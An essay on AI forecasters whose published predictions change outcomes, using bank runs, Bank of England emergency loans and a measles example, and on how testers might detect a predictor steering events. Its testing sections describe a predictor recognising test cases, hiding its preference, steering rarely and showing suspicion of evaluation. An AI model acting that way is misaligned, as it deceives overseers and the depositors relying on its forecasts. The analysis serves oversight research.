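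That reply seems mostly right for a veto, but it is weaker for the tie-breaking rule, which does search for the lowest predicted harm. In the bank example, though, the search covers only three forecasts. An agent that searched millions of plans would have far more opportunity to exploit a gap in the definition.

### Steering by a written rule

A critic could say that the scaffold does exactly what people feared the predictor would do. It works out which future each forecast would bring about, then publishes the forecast that leads to the future it ranks highest. Depositors receive the same number whether a neural network or a few lines of code makes the choice.

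Bengio and colleagues accept that the guarded system is deliberately sensitive to consequences, but they argue that the choice now follows a visible rule. A bank regulator can read the rule, object to it and have it changed, which nobody can do with a goal hidden inside a network. The scaffold also chooses only among forecasts that would be correct, so it can't publish a reassuring but false one unless the predictor has misjudged the reaction. Some choice is also unavoidable, since each of the three forecasts leads to a different future and publishing nothing leads to a fourth.

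This answers the objection about hidden steering better than the one about misleading people. A forecast of 0.02 is correct, but most readers would think it described the bank's finances. They wouldn't learn that the chance was 0.20 before the announcement, or that a forecast of 0.99 would have been just as correct. Someone deciding whether to lend the bank money for ten years would want to know both.

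The scaffold could publish an explanation alongside the number. But the explanation is part of the announcement, and depositors would react to it too.

### When depositors learn the rule

Suppose depositors find out that the system prefers calming forecasts, and some of them start to ignore it. Those depositors behave as they would if nobody had published anything, and the rest react as before. If the true chance of failure is a weighted average of the two reactions, the results are as follows:

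| Share of depositors who ignore the forecast | Lowest self-consistent forecast | What the scaffold does | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | Announces 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One third | 0.08 | Announces 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One half | About 0.60 | Stays silent | 0.20 |

The calming forecast gradually weakens as more depositors ignore the system. Once more than about 44% ignore it, no low forecast comes true. If half ignore it, the only self-consistent forecast is about 0.60, which the guardrail blocks.

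So the design should fail by withholding forecasts before it starts publishing false ones, provided the predictor detects the change in depositors' behavior. It may not, because its training data may predate the rule. Including the history of recent releases in the scaffold's questions would help, but the predictor would still have to infer how people respond to a kind of system that is new to them.

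Depositors who check the record would find little reason for distrust, because about 2% of the banks with a forecast of 0.02 would fail. Exaggerated warnings lack this advantage, since readers can eventually discover the exaggeration. But people don't always judge a forecaster by averages. If the system gives 50 shaky banks a forecast of 0.02 and their fates are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one fails, and its depositors will remember that the forecast reassured them.

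Keeping the rule secret might preserve its effect but would make it harder for outsiders to audit. Bank supervisors face a similar choice about stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025) cites Leitner and Williams's finding that regulators gain from disclosing some information about a test if they can also set the pass mark well.

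The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes the results of its stress tests on banks but, according to *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (2022), doesn't show the details of its 21 models even to the banks. Its first test, in early 2009, covered the 19 largest American banks, and many people credit the published results with restoring confidence and helping to end the financial crisis. A supervisor can evidently keep parts of its method private and still be believed, although the public had no reason to think that the Federal Reserve picked whichever results were most calming.

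### When silence is a warning

Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding a forecast is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. The shaky bank could easily become such a case, because if the supervisor publishes forecasts every month and one bank's is missing, depositors will wonder why.

Suppose a missing forecast alarms depositors as much as an announcement of 0.30 would, so that the bank's chance of failing is 0.62. The guardrail now compares the chance of failure after each announcement with 0.62 instead of 0.20. Announcing 0.20 leads to a chance of 0.32, so the guardrail allows a forecast it used to block. That is the right decision, but the bank is still more likely to fail than when a missing forecast didn't alarm depositors.

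The scaffold could make a missing forecast less revealing by withholding some harmless forecasts too. For example, a system might cover 100 banks and have to withhold its forecasts for five that are in danger. If it publishes the other 95, every missing forecast marks a bank in danger. If it also withholds 20 harmless forecasts at random, only one in five of the banks without a forecast is in danger. Withholding 45 lowers that to one in ten, but the public then loses nearly half of the harmless forecasts.

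A stricter remedy is never to publish forecasts for individual banks, so that people can't infer anything about a bank from the lack of a forecast. That works only while people trust banks in general. *Persuasion and Matching* (2023) summarises a model by Goldstein and Leitner in which a regulator designs its disclosures to minimise the chance of a run. In that model, saying nothing is no longer enough once the average value of banks' assets falls below the level that triggers a run. That fits what happened in 2009, when people were already very worried about large banks and published test results seem to have calmed them.

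### A secret loan and a leaked one

The Bank of England has had to decide whether to disclose its emergency loans to banks. News that a bank needs such a loan works much like a forecast that the bank may fail.

In September 2007 the mortgage lender Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The Bank planned to announce the loan, but the BBC reported it first, on the evening of Thursday 13 September. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report*, long queues formed outside some branches the next day, in the first British bank run since Victorian times. The run stopped only after the government guaranteed deposits.

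A year later, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, two much larger British banks ran short of money. This time the Bank of England lent in secret. According to *Review of the Bank of England's Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (Plenderleith, 2012), HBOS began borrowing on 1 October 2008 and Royal Bank of Scotland on 7 October, and at the peak they owed £61.5 billion between them. Both had repaid everything by mid-January 2009. The Bank told the public about the loans on 24 November 2009, and markets barely reacted.

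The support stayed secret partly through luck. Banks had been swapping mortgages for government bills under a public scheme since April, and the Bank gave most of the secret support in the same form, so traders couldn't tell the two apart. The swaps also stayed off the Bank's weekly balance sheet, where observers had tracked the size of the emergency loan during the Northern Rock crisis through a line called "other assets".

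Very few people knew about the loans. The finance minister approved them but didn't tell the heads of the two parliamentary committees, who would normally hear of such a commitment in confidence. Some members of the committee that sets interest rates didn't know, and the Bank's full board found out only when the public did.

Plenderleith concludes that secrecy was right, given how fragile markets were and what the Northern Rock leak had done. He thinks HBOS would very probably have had to close within days without the loans. But he says nobody can separate the effect of the loans from that of the wider rescue the government announced on 8 October. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on comparing HBOS with Northern Rock, and the two episodes differed in many other ways.

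The Independent drew a different lesson in 2009, arguing that the Bank could have disclosed the loans at once, along with a government promise not to let either bank fail. The Treasury Committee thought the authorities should have announced the Northern Rock loan within hours of deciding on it, and should have planned the announcement of a deposit guarantee in advance. On this view, the harm came from announcing bad news without a remedy. A scaffold that can only release or withhold a forecast would miss the option of publishing it together with a rescue, unless its developers let it query the predictor about that option.

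The Bank's test for disclosure resembles the guardrail's. In a statement that HousingWire quoted at the time, the Bank said that confidence usually holds up best if it discloses support only once the news wouldn't itself cause a disturbance. Yet Plenderleith found that the Bank had no regular procedure for reviewing whether disclosure had become safe, and it waited ten months after the last repayment to disclose the support. It later agreed to review any undisclosed support every quarter. A scaffold should probably do the same with the forecasts it withholds, since a forecast that is dangerous to publish now may become harmless within months.

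The Bank of England also changed its weekly report. *Changes to the Bank's weekly reporting regime* (2014) explains that the new report always leaves out the lines that could reveal a secret loan, and that the Bank publishes those figures five quarters later. The report still covers over 90% of the balance sheet by value. Because the omissions are the same every week, readers can't learn anything about a particular week from them. The Bank announced the change months ahead so that nobody would take the new gaps as a sign that a bank was in trouble.

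### Telling only the supervisor

The secret loans suggest that the forecast about the shaky bank could instead go to the supervisor alone. The guardrail can assess this like any other action, by estimating the harm if only the supervisor hears that the chance of failure is 0.20.

The benefit of telling the supervisor depends largely on whether its response stays secret. Suppose the supervisor makes a private loan that cuts the chance of failure to 0.05, but a leak would start a run and raise it to 0.99. Telling the supervisor is then better than silence if the chance of a leak is below about 16%. The Northern Rock loan leaked and the 2008 loans didn't, so a developer has little basis to assume the chance is that low. Plenderleith doubts that the Bank could keep such a secret as well again, because a future rescue may not have a year of market turmoil to help conceal it.

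Even a forecast kept perfectly secret can change behaviour if people know that the supervisor receives forecasts. Clayton and Coppola (2025), in *Financial Regulation and AI*, model a regulator that uses an AI system to predict which assets investors will have to sell cheaply in a crisis, and then intervenes to support prices. Some investors anticipate this and avoid assets whose sale the regulator is likely to tax, which makes the system safer. But the prospect of better prices in a crisis also encourages investors to hold more of the risky assets.

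Clayton and Coppola find that forecasts help most where the regulator already knows what its interventions do. A supervisor who learns that the shaky bank has a 0.20 chance of failing, but doesn't know whether a loan would help, gains much less. Their results are also fairly reassuring about subsidies. Investors take extra risks because of the support they expect on average, so a forecast that only helps the regulator target the same amount of support more precisely doesn't encourage more risk-taking. But if the shaky bank's managers come to expect a rescue whenever the predictor issues a private warning, they have less reason to repair the bank.

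## Testing whether a predictor is steering events

The harm check, the tie-breaking rule and the private warning to the supervisor all depend on the predictor's estimates of how people will react. A predictor that steers events could distort those estimates. Before trusting the finished predictor, someone therefore has to judge whether it ignores its influence, models its influence without preferring any outcome, or chooses answers for their effects.

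The measles example shows how these predictors would differ. An outbreak has a 0.50 chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast of p changes the chance to 0.50 − 0.40p.

| Predictor | Answer if nobody will read it | Answer if the town will read it | True chance after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Impact-aware and neutral | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
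| Steering for a better score | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Steering to protect the town | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The 0.39 comes from minimising the expected Brier loss, which for this town is 1.8p² − 1.4p + 0.5.

### Telling the predictor whether anyone will read its answer

The simplest test is to ask the question twice, saying once that the town will read the answer and once that nobody will. A difference between the answers doesn't prove steering, because every predictor in the table except the blind one changes its answer. An honest impact-aware predictor says 0.50 if nobody will read the forecast and 0.36 if the town will, because it has to allow for the vaccinations its forecast will prompt. If it told the town 0.50, it would be giving a number it expected to be wrong.

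So a change shows only that the predictor takes account of its readers. The tester can then choose the forecast and ask the predictor how likely an outbreak is if the system releases 0.39. If the score-maximising predictor answers honestly, it gives 0.34, which shows that its own forecast of 0.39 didn't match its estimate of the risk. The neutral predictor passes because it estimates a 0.36 chance of an outbreak if its forecast of 0.36 is released. Detecting the same gap from real outbreaks would take data from more than 900 towns by the usual statistical standards.

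This check misses steering whenever the predictor's favoured forecast would come true, as a forecast of 0.99 would at the shaky bank. A predictor that misreports its forecast might also misreport what the forecast would cause, and then we could detect this only by observing what happens in real towns.

An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the predictor ignores the effects of its forecasts. A predictor that gives only counterfactual forecasts would also give the same number both times, but Hudson and Treutlein warn that it might still have adjusted that number to influence people. The answer might also stay the same because the predictor lacks information about how parents react, which the tester can check by asking.

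As a control for all these questions, a tester can ask what share of the town's children got vaccinated last year, then ask again supposing that the system releases 0.90. The estimate should stay the same, because Bengio and colleagues require that releasing an answer change only the predictor's estimates of later events. If the estimate changes, the predictor is treating its own answer as evidence about the town, and its estimates of what a release would cause are unreliable too.

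The test has a flaw because "nobody will read this" is usually false. The testers read both answers to compare them. A capable predictor could infer this and give whatever pair of answers looks innocent. A program could compare the answers and delete them, but the testers would still see the result of the comparison.

### Offering several answers that would come true

When several forecasts would each come true, accuracy doesn't determine which one the predictor chooses, so a pattern in its choices may reveal a preference. Suppose a tester writes questions about three invented banks and lets the predictor choose a forecast for each. The first two are the shaky bank and the slightly healthier one with a baseline of 0.13. The third is like the shaky bank, except that a calming forecast cuts the chance of failure to 0.005 instead of 0.02.

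| How the predictor picks | Shaky bank | Healthier bank | Easily calmed bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates repeatedly from the baseline | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Seeks the best expected score | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Favours bank failures | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Favours bank survival | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

A tester who used only the shaky bank couldn't distinguish a predictor that steers banks toward failure from one that updates its forecast until the forecast stops changing. Testing with all three banks distinguishes all four predictors.

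A real test would need many more questions, since a few picks could fall into a pattern by chance. If a predictor with no preference chose the more certain of two answers half the time, it would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of choosing it on at least 18 of 20 questions. A pattern that strong would meet Bengio and colleagues' standard for inferring intention. But the tester has to name the pattern beforehand, because someone who searched through a thousand unrelated patterns afterwards would have nearly a one in five chance of finding one that strong by luck.

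Even a strong pattern could come from a simple habit, such as favouring the lower number, so the tester has to vary the details until only one explanation fits. A negative result rules out only the preferences that the questions could reveal. For example, if a predictor favoured whichever future used the most paper, questions about these three banks would not reveal it unless the banks' failures affected paper use.

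In the designs of Bengio and colleagues and of Heitzig, code outside the predictor chooses, so the predictor makes no choices for a tester to examine. The tester would instead look for bias in the predictor's estimates of how people react, especially near the dividing line of 0.14.

A predictor could also easily recognise that invented banks with three self-consistent forecasts are a test. If it had a goal of its own, it could choose among the three forecasts at random for invented banks and pick the one it prefers only for real banks.

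### Comparing published and hidden forecasts

A developer who withholds some forecasts at random, in order to measure readers' reactions, can use the same records to look for steering. For a large group of banks like the shaky one, the results would be:

| Predictor's published forecast | Average Brier loss when hidden | Average Brier loss when published | Share of banks that fail after publication |
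|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 32% |
| Impact-aware, 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 14% |
| Impact-aware, 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 99% |

If published forecasts score worse than hidden ones, as they do for the blind predictor here, the predictor has probably failed to account for how readers respond to its forecasts. If they score better, the predictor's influence has made the outcomes easier to predict. We can't tell from the scores whether it aimed to do this, because a neutral predictor that reached 0.99 by repeated updating would have the same record as one that chose 0.99 to improve its score.

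The comparison does show how the forecasts affect the world. If publishing them raises the failure rate from 20% to 99%, that is reason enough to stop, whatever the predictor's motive. A trial with fewer than ten banks in each group would usually detect a difference that large, but it would ruin nearly every bank in the group whose forecasts were published. Developers should therefore look for this effect first on questions where steering would do little damage, such as which road will be busy, though a predictor might behave differently when more is at stake.

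Hidden forecasts can also leak. Hudson and Treutlein expect people who don't get an answer to ask again in slightly different words. If the developer releases the second answer, the bank belongs in the published group, even though the records list its forecast as hidden. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold answers to all closely related questions.

This test is harder to cheat than the others, because the predictor can't know in advance which of its real forecasts the coin toss will hide. But it could still escape detection by steering rarely. If it steered one forecast in a thousand, a trial of 2,000 would contain about two such forecasts and publish about one, far too few to change the averages noticeably.

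### Looking inside the predictor

Researchers with access to the model's internal activity could look for a representation of the predictor's own output as a cause of later events. Finding one would rule out strict blindness but wouldn't show steering, because a neutral predictor also needs that representation to work out that a forecast of 0.36 will come true. Evidence of steering would have to come from how the predictor uses the representation. A researcher could alter which future the model represents as more certain or more desirable, without changing which forecasts would come true. This should shift a steering predictor's forecast toward the favored future but leave a neutral predictor's forecast unchanged.

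The simplest tool is a linear probe. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, uses cats as an example. Researchers record the model's activity in various contexts that involve cats and treat the average as the direction that represents "cat". They could look for "people will act on my answer" in the same way. Like the classifiers that separate test prompts from ordinary ones, such a probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information.

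*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model learns to describe a piece of the activity in words, and another learns to rebuild the activity from the description. Descriptions score higher when they allow a closer reconstruction. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

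They also tested whether the model uses what the text describes. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet, the description indicated a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. A similar edit to a predictor's expectations about depositors would be close to the experiment needed here.

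So far the tool has been more useful for detecting whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of unspoken suspicion in 16% of cases on a test of destructive behaviour, 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by making the tests more realistic, and signs of suspicion became rarer.

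A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change the results. According to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on tests of misaligned behaviour, but 8% once researchers subtracted the activity associated with being tested. A developer could repeat the invented-bank questions with that activity suppressed and see whether the picks change. The problem may be hard to avoid, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* finds that models can already distinguish tests after only their initial training on text.

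Finding a hidden goal is harder. Anthropic gave automated auditors a model trained to have one. Auditors with the text tool identified the goal 12% to 15% of the time, and those without it less than 3%. But the planted goal produced dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe, and a forecaster that outputs a single number would leave far fewer clues. The tool's descriptions also sometimes contain invented details, and producing them takes too much computation to do at every step of a long piece of reasoning.

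Reading the forecaster's written reasoning takes less effort, but is probably becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining how neural networks work to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that a team at Google DeepMind had announced a year earlier.

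A full account of a network could in principle be used to certify that a predictor isn't steering events, by showing that no part of the network compares futures in order to choose a forecast. Partial tools can detect steering but can't rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor designed to be easier to inspect. A component called the Explainer generates statements relevant to a question, such as "depositors will read this forecast", and the predictor assigns each one a probability. The final answer depends on those probabilities, so an explanation that doesn't support the answer lowers the predictor's accuracy during training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly solves the problem of finding out what information a system holds, because some of that information may never be expressed as statements.

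### Why behaviour can't certify the training

Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from a system's outward behaviour. Invariance means that relabelling equally likely futures doesn't change the system's answers. To demonstrate a violation, a tester must find a relabelling that moves the events in question while preserving the past and every prior probability. This is easy for coin tosses, but for a bank's survival, the relabelling would also have to move everything that depends on it, including customers' savings and rivals' profits. If the tester can't construct such a relabelling, they have no matching question to compare, and a bias towards the bank's failure can go unnoticed.

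The requirement also applies to the training process, and examining a finished predictor reveals little about how it was trained. Proper training can produce a predictor that fails the invariance test, and even a useless predictor can pass it. Testing experimentally whether training meets the formal condition would require repeating the training many times.

Bengio and colleagues hope instead for a training objective that has the property by construction. In one version, the first part would find explanations for the frozen record, and the second would work out what those explanations imply about the future. A block between the two parts would prevent errors in the second from changing the explanations. Bengio and colleagues haven't shown that this design satisfies the formal definition, but anyone who can read the training code can check that the block is there.

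Outside assessors are starting to get that kind of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four of them in November 2026. One of the four, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months, with access to selected checkpoints, training data and records of changes made during training. It will first examine the claim that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. An assessor with similar access to a forecasting company could find out whether anyone had ever chosen a checkpoint by its live Brier score. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. OpenAI can also ask assessors to remove confidential evidence from their reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

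### What to tell the people who read the forecasts

Most readers can't run any of these tests, so they depend on what the developer discloses. Above all, they need to know whether a forecast is counterfactual, conditional or self-referential, since an honest forecast for the shaky bank could be 0.20, 0.32 or 0.02 depending on which question it answers.

The developer should also disclose whether the predictor's training used outcomes that its own forecasts may have influenced. A promise not to train on live results isn't enough, because those results could still have affected which checkpoint the developer chose or entered a later training run as ordinary evidence. A useful statement would cover when the training record ends, whether that record includes the earlier forecasts along with the outcomes, and how the developer chose the released version.

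The developer should also publish the release rule, which covers what harm the check looks for, how much added risk it allows, how it chooses among self-consistent forecasts, and what a missing forecast means. It should do this once for the whole system, before any bank is in trouble, because a note about one bank would itself be news about that bank. If publishing the exact threshold would make the system easier to manipulate, an outside auditor should at least see it.

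Developers should report accuracy separately for published and hidden forecasts, because a single average could conceal that a predictor scores well by making its published forecasts come true. Developers who have tested for steering should also report what their tests could have detected. For example, readers can evaluate a statement such as "We found no preference for bank failures in 200 invented cases", but no current test can establish that a predictor does not steer events.
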